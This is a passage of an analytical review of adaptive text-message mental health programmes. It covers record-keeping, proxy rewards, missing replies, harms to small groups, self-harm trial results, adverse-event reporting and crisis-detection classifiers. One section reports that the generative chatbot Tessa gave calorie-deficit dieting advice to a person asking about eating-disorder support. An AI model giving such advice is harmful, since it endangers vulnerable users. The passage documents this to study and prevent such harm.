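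Fixed probabilities still let researchers analyse the messages afterwards, as they did with StayWell's 2020 data. If the later StayWell software had switched to random draws and recorded the switch, the 97 people could have contributed to the analysis of single messages. However, random sending is not always the safest fallback. An extra reminder to brush one's teeth does little harm, but a texting service that cannot access its list of people who have opted out should send nothing until it can.

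All of this depends on good records. Besides the model updates and probabilities mentioned earlier, Ghosh and colleagues recommend saving, for each decision:

- the data exactly as the algorithm received them, including any estimates that filled gaps;
- the seed (the starting number for the random-number generator), which allows an exact replay;
- the version of the code, and the time according to the person's own device.

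In one HeartSteps trial, the algorithm used estimated step counts when the real ones arrived late, and the system later overwrote the estimates with the real counts. The real counts were more accurate, but researchers could no longer reconstruct some of the decisions the algorithm had based on the estimates. Saving the wrong values is worse. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an engineering fault in Oralytics made the data from 7 of the 79 participants unusable. An alarm that checks only whether the database accepted an entry can miss such a fault. After each update, the Oralytics and MiWaves teams rebuilt the model from the stored data and compared it with the one in use, which tests whether the records are complete enough to reproduce it.

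Repairing a fault during a trial changes the treatment being tested, so researchers have a reason to leave small faults alone. When the MiWaves team corrected its time-of-day fault, it gave the new code its own version number so that analysts can tell which decisions came before the repair.

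## Harms that adaptive selection and generated text can cause

Software that works as designed can still harm people, for example by increasing a measure that has little to do with their health or by sending a sensible text to someone in no state to receive it. Researchers have observed some of these harms in mental health programmes and some in related systems. Others are so far only predictions from how the algorithms work.

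### Rewards that miss the goal

An algorithm rewarded for replies will send more of the messages that get replies, regardless of why people answer. One StayWell tip suggested that readers remember a time when they had improved their mood and try the same thing again. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues report that one participant answered with a remark about dying. StayWell's reward was the mood rating, so this answer did not count in the tip's favour, but a system rewarded for replies would have counted it as a success.

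Nobody has shown a mental health texting programme drifting towards provocative messages in this way, so the harm is still hypothetical. But some programmes do use this type of reward. In Northwestern University's pilot, the reward is engagement. Kumar and colleagues' system can use clicks on links as well as helpfulness ratings, and an alarming headline may well get more clicks than a useful one.

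A diet app shows how a reward can stop matching its purpose partway through a programme. In LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, the phone detects when someone arrives at a restaurant or grocery shop, and an algorithm decides whether to send a reminder. The goal is for people to choose less salty food, but the phone cannot observe what they choose. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, explain that they decided against asking participants because the questions would be a burden, many would go unanswered, and the answers might be inaccurate. Instead, they rewarded the algorithm when someone opened the app within 30 minutes.

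The team considers opening the app a good substitute measure in the first months, when people still need it to find low-salt options. By the last month, someone who has learned to choose well may no longer open it. The algorithm would then count her reminders as ineffective and send fewer, although they might still help her keep the habit. The team expected this and accepted it, partly because fewer messages mean less burden. The same could happen in a mental health programme to someone who has learned to handle panic without her phone.

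StayWell's mood ratings have the opposite weakness, because some useful skills feel bad to practise at first. One of its texts advises people to communicate assertively when they feel disrespected. Someone who follows that advice may have an argument, rate her mood as 3 that evening and be better off a month later. The algorithm would send her fewer such tips. A symptom questionnaire every two weeks would at least let the team check whether symptoms were improving along with the mood ratings.

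### Exploration at a bad moment

Exploration can happen when a participant is having a bad day, and the software cannot always detect this. StayWell's model had the weekday, the participant's average mood over the past week and the history of earlier tips. If a participant's father died on Tuesday, the model would have no record of it on Wednesday morning and might send a text saying that finding ways to play and laugh is "super important". A fixed programme could make the same mistake, but exploration adds the risk that the software sends a kind of tip that has already gone badly for that participant.

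No trial has measured this harm. StayWell provides some reassurance, because results from the group that received only randomly chosen messages make it unlikely that any category lowered mood by more than about 0.1 points on average. However, an average can hide rare bad reactions. If one message in 100 lowered someone's mood by three points and the others did nothing, the average would fall by only 0.03. The remark about dying is also inconclusive, because the tip may have upset the participant or prompted them to disclose a thought they already had.

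### People who do not answer

Suppose a service pools everyone's mood ratings to choose which of two tips to send. Most of its users are doing fairly well and usually reply, while the rest are struggling and rarely do.

| | Share of users | Reply rate | Mood after tip A | Mood after tip B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing fairly well | 60% | 90% | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Struggling | 40% | 20% | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| True average | | | 5.4 | 5.7 |
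| Average among replies | | | 6.5 | 6.2 |

Tip B is better than tip A overall, and much better for people who are struggling. But those people send only 13 per cent of the replies, so the algorithm calculates that A is better and sends it to everyone. With data on who was struggling, it could send each group the right tip, but a programme like StayWell gets that data mainly from ratings that these users don't send.

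If the programme measured distress at sign-up, it could also give more weight to replies from groups that seldom answer. Dividing each reply by its group's reply rate recovers the true averages in this example. That correction fails when the message itself stops people from replying. Suppose a tip leaves 80 per cent of people at 6.5 and upsets the other 20 per cent, who drop to 3 and don't reply. Its true average is 5.8, but the software calculates 6.5 from the replies and will choose it over a harmless tip that leaves everyone at 6.2.

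More data would not correct this error, because the upset people would still be missing. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) shows that ignoring missing results biases the estimated rewards and can lead to "linear regret", in which the total loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The paper proposes algorithms that allow for missing results, including cases where the result itself affects whether it is reported. These algorithms rely on assumptions about why people don't reply, which a service can check only by contacting some of those people another way.

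StayWell's separate models avoided the pooled version of this problem, but someone who answered a fifth of the questions would supply only about 12 ratings in 60 days, too few for the algorithm to choose her messages much better than at random. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues say that missing ratings may have made their algorithm less effective.

In Kumar and colleagues' programme, the bandit earned higher ratings than random choice among users who had been active in the previous 48 hours. The advantage was less pronounced among those who had not, which is a smaller benefit rather than a harm. The comparison was exploratory and left out the 870 users who never gave a rating.

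Trials can overlook people who quit or supply too little data, and StayWell and DIAMANTE both left out some of these participants. If an algorithm drives some people away, they will be missing from both its data and the trial's main result.

### Small groups

A pooled algorithm can also serve a small group badly even when everyone replies. Suppose tip A is 0.1 points better than tip B for 94 per cent of users and a full point worse for the other 6 per cent. A is still better on average, by 0.034 points, so an algorithm that cannot distinguish the groups will send A to everyone, including the 6 per cent who would do better with B.

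Of StayWell's 1,121 participants, 69 (6%) were Latinx or Hispanic. StayWell's separate models prevented larger groups' data from outweighing theirs, but the trial was far too small to show whether the algorithm worked for them, with only 27 in the adaptive group and 18 in the random group. Even if all 45 had supplied final scores, the trial could reliably have detected only a difference of at least about 4 points on the PHQ-8, which is more than the whole sample improved on average.

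Researchers in this field have therefore argued, but not shown, that these programmes work less well for minorities, and there is some evidence that this isn't inevitable. In DIAMANTE, 38 per cent of participants were Latinx or Hispanic and 24 per cent preferred Spanish. The adaptive messages did best among patients of San Francisco's public clinics, who were more likely to speak Spanish and had less education than the online recruits. But Aguilera does not report the effect separately by ethnicity or language, and only 13 Spanish speakers were in the adaptive group.

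Adding group membership to the model lets the algorithm learn different rules for different people, but slowly. Models built for small samples pull uncertain effects towards zero, and LowSalt4Life 2 does this most strongly for effects that depend on several characteristics at once. This stops a few ratings from producing extreme estimates, but it also means the model will treat a Spanish-speaking night worker much like everyone else until it has a lot of data from people like her. Designers can reduce the delay by recruiting more people from small groups at the start, as DIAMANTE did.

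### Messages that discourage

Two kinds of feedback message in DIAMANTE compared people's steps with a goal, and bluntly told some of them that they had missed it. These two kinds made up about 46 per cent of the adaptive group's feedback choices, or roughly 78 messages per person over 24 weeks. The goals averaged about 4,000 steps a day, but the group averaged about 3,500 over the trial, so many people must have missed their goals often.

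All of these people had symptoms of depression, and someone who already thinks of herself as a failure may take such a message as confirmation. The message would also arrive just after an inactive day, which may have been one of her worst. The trial did not test whether these messages discouraged anyone. Its algorithm was unlikely to detect this because it was rewarded for steps, so a text that made someone walk further and feel worse would have counted as a success. The trial also put "You reached your goal" and "you did not reach your goal" in one category, so the algorithm could separate their effects only through its information about recent steps.

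Interviews provide direct evidence that messages can discourage people. One Small Steps user felt she had failed if she left a message unanswered. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* reports an exercise study of a related system, in which one of the low-rated texts about inactivity warned that skipping a 30-minute walk would increase the risk of weight gain, poor sleep and heart problems. A low rating doesn't prove harm, but it is a good reason to test such texts before sending them to people with depression. "A ten-minute walk would count today" also encourages walking, but without the reproach.

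### More self-harm after skills training

The best evidence that sensible content can do harm comes from a trial that used no learning algorithm. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) tested two programmes for adults who reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. They randomised 18,882 outpatients at four American health systems between 2015 and 2018.

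One group was offered care management, in which staff regularly assessed patients' suicide risk and helped them get suitable treatment. Another was offered online videos teaching four DBT skills: mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, opposite action (acting against an emotion's urge) and paced breathing. For up to a year, a skills coach sent this group messages encouraging them to practise. The third group continued with usual care. According to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the software assigned patients automatically from their records and nobody contacted the usual-care group. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering a programme, whether or not people accepted.

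The researchers then searched health and death records for each patient's first act of self-harm over 18 months. The hazard ratio in the table compares the rate of first self-harm with the rate under usual care, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Patients analysed | Patients who self-harmed | Estimated risk | Hazard ratio (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | 3.1% | – |
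| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 3.3% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 3.9% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

The risk figures come from the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). The trial's published abstract gives 3.27 per cent for both usual care and care management, which looks like an error because usual care had ten fewer cases in a group of nearly the same size.

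For every 1,000 people offered skills training, about eight more harmed themselves than under usual care. This result was only just statistically significant after allowing for the two comparisons. The hazard ratio was 1.17 with a broader definition of self-harm and 1.34 with a narrower one, limited to death or hospitalisation. Neither increase was statistically significant. The true increase could be smaller than 29 per cent, but the trial provides no evidence that the skills reduced self-harm in this group.

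Simon and colleagues suggest that some patients were dissatisfied with such a limited programme and became more discouraged. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* quotes this explanation and adds that the trial taught four skills from a much larger therapy, without any in-person contact. Simon stresses that the programme had no way to get feedback on how patients were receiving its messages. He thinks a team should stop contacting someone who finds the messages unhelpful.

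The pattern of participation seems to fit the first explanation, but it is weak evidence that giving up on the videos caused anyone to self-harm. Patients who started a programme and stopped within three months had the highest risk, and those who actively declined had the lowest. However, people chose whether to stop, and those in the worst state may have been the most likely to try a programme and then give up. The same pattern also appeared with care management, which raised the overall risk very little if at all.

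*Feasibility, Acceptability, and Potential Efficacy of a Self-Guided Internet-Delivered Dialectical Behavior Therapy* cites a commentary that blamed the trial's results partly on how the programme was delivered. Only 39 per cent of those offered the skills actively engaged with them. Such low take-up would explain a lack of benefit better than an increase in harm. If the offer affected only the people who engaged, their risk would have risen by about 2 percentage points.

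StayWell's texts teach some of the same skills, including mindfulness and slow breathing. StayWell didn't exclude people with suicidal thoughts, and its eight-item questionnaire omits the question about such thoughts that Simon and colleagues used to find their patients. The Simon trial does not show that StayWell harmed anyone, because most StayWell participants were probably at much lower risk and the two programmes differed in length and format. But it does mean that a designer cannot call a tip safe just because it comes from an effective therapy.

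### Tessa and generated text

Researchers built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) describes how it failed. The version the researchers tested could send only prewritten replies, and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said that by design it "couldn't go off the rails". In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers.

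In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder herself, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It listed "healthy eating habits" and then told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating at most 2,000 calories a day and running a deficit of 500 to 1,000. NEDA took the chatbot down within a day of receiving her screenshots. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the new feature. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told her organisation about the change and it would not have approved it.

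A mental health programme has therefore given harmful advice, though there is no record of how many users received it or whether it made anyone ill. The advice might have been unremarkable in a general diet app, so a filter that checks only for obviously dangerous words could have missed it. The researchers had tested an earlier version, so their results were no longer evidence about the product people were using.

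Prewritten text was not clearly safe either. In October 2022 another eating-disorder specialist had complained that Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass said this came from the scripted part of the program, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. StayWell's approved library contains one text suggesting that people reward themselves with a favourite snack and another urging them to exercise. Both are reasonable for most people but could be a problem for someone who binges or exercises compulsively. StayWell's entry criteria did not exclude people with eating disorders.

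Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and a current one may well handle Maxwell's question properly. But recent studies of generated messages have not tested this. In the exercise study and the 2026 study of antidepressant reminders, people rated messages, and most raters in the exercise study were university students. The 2025 Therabot trial did measure symptoms, but symptoms can improve on average even if a few replies are dangerous.

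Small tests cannot rule out rare failures. If one generated message in 1,000 were harmful, a test of 500 messages would have about a 61 per cent chance of finding none. At that rate, a service that sent one message a day to 54,000 people would send about 54 harmful messages a day. A team would need to check about 3,000 messages to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful message. The sample would need to include replies to people in distress, because a bad answer matters most then.

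### Texts in place of care

Daily supportive texts may also lead people to put off seeing a therapist. This has been argued but not shown, and Simon and colleagues' trial provides some evidence against it. Patients offered either programme used other mental health services about as much as those in usual care did. But all the patients in that trial had access to specialist care, as SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* points out. StayWell's participants may have had less access, and of the 716 who answered a question about past treatment, 20 per cent had never had any. StayWell's trial did not report whether the texts made them more or less likely to seek treatment.

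Organisations can also replace human care with software. While promoting Tessa, NEDA closed a helpline that had run for more than 20 years. Its chief executive had told helpline volunteers that the organisation would move towards "AI-assisted technology", though she later said the two decisions were separate. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reports that Tessa went offline less than a week after the plan became public. People who had relied on the helpline then had neither service, although NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of other resources. A service can avoid this by keeping its human alternative open until the software has a record of safe use, but it must then pay for both.

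### Safeguards and what they cost

An approved message library prevents the kind of advice Tessa gave, as long as nobody can add messages without review. Whether it prevents other harms depends on what the reviewers look for. StayWell's reviewers checked whether each text was clear and fitted one category, but Arévalo Avalos and colleagues do not describe a separate check for people whom a text might hurt. In a second review, reviewers could identify who should not receive each text. The software could then withhold the snack and exercise tips from anyone who reports an eating disorder, which would reduce the variety of messages very little.

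The main drawback of a fixed library is that it cannot respond to what people write, which frustrated participants in the exercise study. This matters less in programmes where people are never asked to describe their day, because they aren't led to expect a personal answer.

Limits on selection probabilities preserve the data researchers need, but a lower limit also forces the software to keep sending options that seem to do badly. With seven options and a minimum of 5 per cent each, the software must send one of the six that look worse at least 30 per cent of the time, or on 18 days out of 60. This is reasonable when all the options are mild, but hard to justify if a participant's mood has dropped every time she received a certain kind of tip.

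A better rule would let the limits depend on the person's state. After a very low mood rating, for example, the software could send only texts from a short list that clinicians had approved for bad days. The programme would then collect no data on whether other texts help on those days, when a good choice might matter most. Choosing at random from the list would still provide some data on which of the approved texts help. This rule cannot protect people who don't send a rating, so a programme also needs a cautious default for them.

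Human review before sending is the strongest check on generated text, and the most expensive. At 30 seconds per message, checking one message a day for 54,000 people would take 450 hours a day, or about 56 full-time reviewers. Checking a sample costs far less and can find common faults, but most of the rare ones will reach someone. Teams can also have a language model write thousands of texts in advance, then review them all and send only those. That gives people more variety than 192 texts, though the programme still can't tailor a text to what someone wrote that morning.

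Of the safeguards, Simon and colleagues' result most directly supports excluding high-risk people, since their patients did no better with the skills than without them. Psychiatric News (2022) reports that the researchers said the findings count against these low-intensity programmes, but not against identifying and addressing suicide risk.

Exclusion also has drawbacks. People who have no other care may lose the only support on offer, and the trial cannot show how they would have fared. The programme collects no data on the people it turns away, so it does not become safer for them. A question at sign-up also assesses risk only on that day, and a person's risk can change during a 60-day programme.

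Simon's point about feedback suggests that programmes should also stop or change the messages when someone finds them unhelpful. Adaptive programmes already ask for ratings, so after several low ones in a row the software could pause the tips and ask whether the person wants fewer messages, a different kind or contact with a human. Some people who might have benefited later would leave, and someone would have to be available when a person accepts the offer of human contact.

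## Detecting harm and responding to people in crisis

Safeguards such as pausing the tips work only if someone notices that a participant is getting worse. Many trials of digital programmes never check for this, and the trials that do check often define harm in ways that suit drugs better than text messages.

### What counts as harm

In a drug trial, an adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence, whether or not the treatment caused it. The event is serious if it causes death, threatens life, requires a hospital stay, causes disability or a birth defect, or is medically important for another reason in doctors' judgment. Seriousness depends on these criteria rather than on how bad the event feels, so a migraine that ruins a day is severe but not serious. Researchers should also judge each event's relatedness, meaning whether the treatment or the trial itself caused it.

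Trials of psychological programmes use the same medical definitions of adverse events, so they can record common illnesses but miss harm to relationships. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial with socially anxious university students, the most common adverse events were fever and colds. If a tip about assertiveness led a participant to fall out with her sister, the trial might not record it because it isn't a medical event.

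Mental health researchers look for several kinds of harm. One is deterioration, in which symptoms worsen, usually by more than a stated threshold. Another is the development of new symptoms. Some researchers also count non-response, in which symptoms fail to improve, because the programme may have kept the person from a treatment that works.

In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of 20 specialists how to adapt the drug-trial definitions. Of the 18 who completed the final round, 83 per cent agreed that a digital programme could not plausibly cause a birth defect. Nearly all wanted to count suicide attempts and increased self-harm as serious even when nobody goes to hospital, and 89 per cent wanted to do the same for any harm lasting more than six months.

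The panel found distress during treatment harder to classify. Facing a feared situation is upsetting, and 89 per cent agreed that such short-term distress is part of therapy and not an adverse event, but 83 per cent wanted researchers to monitor it in case it lasts. This compromise is sensible when a programme has a therapist, who can tell a hard week from a decline, but StayWell had only a daily mood rating and two questionnaires 60 days apart. The panel's views are also only opinions, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that make digital programmes.

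### How often researchers look for harm

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events. Trials with schizophrenia patients and trials of apps that track symptoms were more likely to report them.

When people use a programme alone, no clinician is there to notice that someone looks worse. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies of such programmes for young people. Twelve described how they assessed adverse events, and eight reported them as an outcome. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023) selected 23 studies because they addressed safety or risk, but eight of those had collected no safety data.

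Researchers who report no adverse events in a trial may have failed to recognise them. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023) examined 23 registered trials, seven of which reported that no adverse events had occurred. Some trials that reported none also listed reasons participants dropped out that would have met the definition of an adverse event.

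Even careful records can leave it unclear whether a programme caused harm. In *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis*, Allan, Ward and colleagues (2024) collected 593 original event reports from 18 evaluations of digital programmes for people with psychosis. Many of the reports were about psychiatric admissions or worsening psychosis. The research teams had judged only 29 (4.9 per cent) to be related to the programme or the trial.

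That low figure is mildly reassuring, but it depends on the teams' own judgements about individual cases. People with psychosis are often admitted to hospital anyway, and nobody can tell from one report whether an app contributed. More than a quarter of the studies also gave no judgement for some or all of their events. Comparing the groups would avoid the need for these judgements, but the shared reports did not show whether each event occurred in a programme group or a control group.

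Some trials publish the number of serious adverse events in both the treatment and comparison groups. *Digital Therapeutics for People with Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* lists a trial of SlowMo, a therapy for paranoia, with 25 serious adverse events in the treatment group, which would look alarming without the 26 in the group that got usual care.

### Deterioration and the size of trial needed to detect it

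Linardon and colleagues could calculate a deterioration rate for 13 groups of app users. On average, 6.7 per cent got worse (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 10.1), but the rates varied a lot between trials.

People also get worse without an app. The odds of deterioration with an app were 0.79 times those in the control groups (interval 0.62 to 1.01). If 6.7 per cent of app users deteriorate, this ratio implies that about 8.3 per cent of controls do, with a plausible range of 6.6 to 10.4 per cent. Apps therefore seem unlikely to increase deterioration on average, at least in the minority of trials that measured it.

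The evidence on online CBT without a therapist is similar. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* pooled individual records from 3,805 people and found clinically significant deterioration in 5.8 per cent of those who got the therapy and 9.1 per cent of controls. These are net figures, so a programme that prevented deterioration in five people out of 100 and caused it in two others would still look protective.

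The reported rate of worsening also depends on how large a change is counted. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports that depression scores worsened by a clinically important amount in 7.9 per cent of app users after eight weeks, and by any amount in 27.6 per cent. Much of the second figure is probably ordinary fluctuation, since scores also worsened by some amount in 44.4 per cent of the control group.

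StayWell did not report a deterioration rate. If individual changes in score followed a bell curve, a rough estimate from its published averages is that about 6 per cent of the people who completed the final questionnaire, or about 60 of 949, finished at least five points worse on the PHQ-8 than they started. The researchers could use their data to count the actual number and compare the three groups.

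For rarer events, trials of this size provide little reassurance even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that none of the 378 people in StayWell's adaptive group had suffered some serious harm. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among 378 people is (1 − *p*)³⁷⁸. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/378) ≈ 0.8%

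The upper limit on the rate of harm is roughly 3 divided by the number of people. For StayWell's 378 people, that gives 0.8 per cent, which would mean about 430 people harmed in a service with 54,000 subscribers. The calculation assumes that the researchers would have noticed every case. StayWell got final scores from only 313 of the 378, and its paper describes no questions about adverse events, so the true limit is higher.

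A modest increase in a common harm is also hard to detect. Suppose 6.7 per cent of people deteriorate without a programme and 10 per cent with it. For 80 per cent power at the usual significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.067 × 0.933 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.067)² ≈ 1,100

With about 315 people per group supplying final scores, StayWell had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting such an increase. Deterioration would have had to double, to about 13 per cent, before the trial could detect it reliably. Yet in a service with 54,000 subscribers, the smaller increase would mean about 1,800 extra people getting worse. Self-harm is rarer, and Simon and colleagues needed more than 6,000 patients per group to find the increase they reported.

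### Harm among people who leave

These calculations leave out the people most likely to have had a bad experience, including the 54 whom StayWell excluded for texting "STOP". If half of those 54 had deteriorated, the estimated rate would rise from about 6 to nearly 9 per cent. The researchers also removed 97 people after the coding error, and another 172 never completed the final questionnaire. If none of these 323 people deteriorated, the rate among all 1,272 who enrolled would be about 5 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be about 30 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, since people also leave because they are bored or have recovered.

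Missing data can reverse a comparison. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a small trial in which 3 per cent of those who completed the programme deteriorated, compared with 8 per cent of the control group. Counting people with missing scores as having deteriorated raised the programme's figure to 12.1 per cent. These figures are based on only a handful of people, so neither comparison is firm evidence.

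Arévalo Avalos and colleagues report only the total number of "STOP" messages. Breaking that number down by group would be a simple safety check. If more people quit when they received tips than when they didn't, that would suggest the tips annoyed or upset some of them. A programme could also get permission at sign-up to email people who quit, ask why they left and invite them to complete the final questionnaire.

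In *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues (2025) reviewed 77 studies of people with depression or bipolar disorder who regularly recorded their mood. Only 15 studies reported adverse events, and they counted only people who dropped out because of them, which left out anyone who felt worse but continued. When the reviewers pooled these studies, they found that about 2 per cent of participants reported worse mood and 4 per cent reported stress or burden. They could not tell whether mood tracking was the cause.

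A daily mood question might make people dwell on how bad they feel, particularly if their ratings are falling and they feel unable to change them. Comparing StayWell's three groups could not have revealed this harm, because all three received the question.

### StayWell's keyword alerts

StayWell also used software to identify people in immediate danger by searching their replies for words such as "kill", "die" and "hurt", and their Spanish equivalents. When the software found one, it emailed the research team, and a staff member read the message within 24 hours.

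The system sent 20 alerts during the trial, and 19 were false. Some went off because the software looked for strings of letters rather than whole words, so it found "kill" in "skills" and "die" in "San Diego". Another went off because a participant wrote that her back hurt.

Matching whole words would remove the first two kinds of error but could miss useful variants, such as "killing". Searching for strings can miss variants too, since "suicidal" does not contain "suicide" and "dying" does not contain "die". The paper gives only examples of its keywords, so the full list may have included these forms.

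The one true alert came from the participant who had answered a tip about improving mood with a remark about dying. The principal investigator texted that the reply had raised concern and asked the participant to confirm that they were safe, and they answered yes. The investigator then explained that nobody regularly monitored the messages, and gave the numbers of a suicide hotline and a crisis text line. The participant finished the study without another alert.

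This was a reasonable response for a research team without a crisis service, but a wait of up to 24 hours is too long for someone in immediate danger. A person who regretted having said anything could also easily answer "yes", and the published exchange contains no further questions about suicidal thoughts or plans.

Nobody knows how many people the alerts missed. The alerts alone are enough to calculate what share of them were true (1 in 20). Calculating sensitivity, the share of real cases that a system detects, also requires a count of missed cases, and the researchers do not report reading the messages that set off no alert. Participants sent roughly 50,000 mood ratings, most of them presumably a single digit, so the team could set aside the single-digit replies and read every reply that contained words.

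That would still miss people who never wrote about their thoughts. StayWell asked for a number, and someone in despair could answer "1" every day without setting off a keyword alert. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), 20.5 per cent of the 650 adults screened, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, reported recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. At that rate, about 230 of StayWell's 1,121 participants would have had such thoughts. The keyword system identified only one person, though most of the 230 would probably not have been in immediate danger.

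### Better classifiers and their false alarms

A program can be trained to assess the whole message. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) tested one at an American company that provides mental health care online. Its patients sent 102,471 messages to their clinicians in October 2022, and about one in 180 described a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. A broad keyword filter picked out 9,795 messages, of which 6 per cent described real crises. A statistical model then scored those messages, and 66 per cent of the ones it flagged were real crises. Adding the model would have reduced the number of messages the team had to read from about 316 a day to about 26.

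The researchers could estimate sensitivity because people also reviewed the messages that the system had not flagged. They report that it found about 98 per cent of crises, but the paper gives the number missed by the filter as four in one place and 28 in another. The larger number would reduce the figure to about 93 per cent. Some of the missed messages used phrases not on the list, such as "not feeling okay".

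Language models can interpret phrases missing from a word list, but they are not always more accurate than one. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with a word list adapted to teenagers' slang. Each found 86 per cent of the suicide-related entries that human readers had marked, but the language model raised more false alarms. The researchers had not trained it on teenagers' messages, and a newer model might well do better.

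Even correctly detected entries were often not emergencies. In a larger set of entries, about a fifth of those related to suicide were jokes or exaggeration, such as a complaint about missing a bus. Only 14.5 per cent expressed the writer's own sincere, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

Glasner and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to check conversations with Sona, a mental health chatbot. In test conversations that clinicians had labelled, it flagged all 58 that showed active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 that did not. The table compares these systems with StayWell's alerts and with another chatbot's crisis detector, described in *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations*.

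| System | Tested on | Cases found | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| StayWell's keywords | Replies from 1,121 adults | Unknown | 5% |
| Keyword filter and model (Swaminathan and colleagues) | 102,471 patient messages | 93–98% | 66% |
| Word list (Bloom and colleagues) | 171,468 phone entries | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini (Bloom and colleagues) | The same entries | 86% | 36% |
| Health chatbot's detector | 178 test messages | 83% | 98% |
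| Claude Opus 4.7 (Glasner and colleagues) | 367 test conversations | 100% | 97% |

The figures in the last column are not comparable, because they depend on how common crises were in each test. More than half of the health chatbot's test messages described a crisis, while nearly all messages in real use are harmless, so the test had fewer opportunities for false alarms than real use would.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 describe a crisis. At the error rates in its test, Claude Opus 4.7 would detect all 100 but also flag about 0.65 per cent of the other 99,900, or roughly 650 messages, so only 13 per cent of its alerts would be correct. The health chatbot's detector would find 83 crises and raise about 2,700 false alarms, so only 3 per cent of its alerts would be correct. A texting programme might do better because a language model is unlikely to misclassify single-digit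 replies. It might also do worse, because Glasner and colleagues excluded ambiguous conversations, which are the hardest to judge, from their harmless test cases.

The perfect detection rate is also uncertain, because it is based on 58 cases and the true rate could be as low as 94 per cent. Glasner and colleagues say they could not measure how many cases the system missed in real use. Clinicians looked for missed cases and found none, but they read only the conversations of people who had already reported suicidal thoughts or set off an alert.

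### After the alert

Sona's classifier analyses each conversation after it ends and alerts a team of clinicians. The chatbot also asks a standard question about suicidal thoughts at the start and after 30 days, and any answer other than "not at all" triggers an alert. The participant immediately sees phone numbers for crisis services, and a clinician tries to call the participant. If the call is answered, the clinician asks a short set of questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Depending on the answers, the clinician may then do a fuller assessment and help the participant write a safety plan.

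On average, the clinicians first tried to reach people within 12 minutes. But of the 172 people who set off alerts in the study's second phase, they reached only 73 (42 per cent). In the first phase, before they began sending texts, they reached 31 per cent. The texts may not explain the whole improvement, because the two phases recruited different people, but 28 of the 98 successful contacts in the second phase were made by text. A texting programme could use the same method with the system it already has.

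Across both phases, 75 people completed the risk questions, and one was having suicidal thoughts at the time. A county crisis service and the police checked on this person, who did not need to go to hospital. The clinicians had tried and failed to reach the same person after an alert a month earlier. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the calls prevented any harm.

The calls can also have unwanted effects. Several participants were surprised to hear from a human, including some who remembered reading that they might get a call. Glasner and colleagues suspect that this warning led some people to hide suicidal thoughts.

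Staffing is the main practical difference between these approaches. StayWell only needed someone to check email for alerts every day. With 54,000 subscribers, its system would send about 17 alerts a day, nearly all false, which one person could read in minutes. At the rate in Sona's second phase, a service of the same size would produce nearly 800 alerts a day. If each took half an hour, clinicians would spend about 400 hours a day on them, or 50 full shifts. Most of those alerts came from the standard question. The conversations alone would produce about 140 a day, enough for nine shifts.

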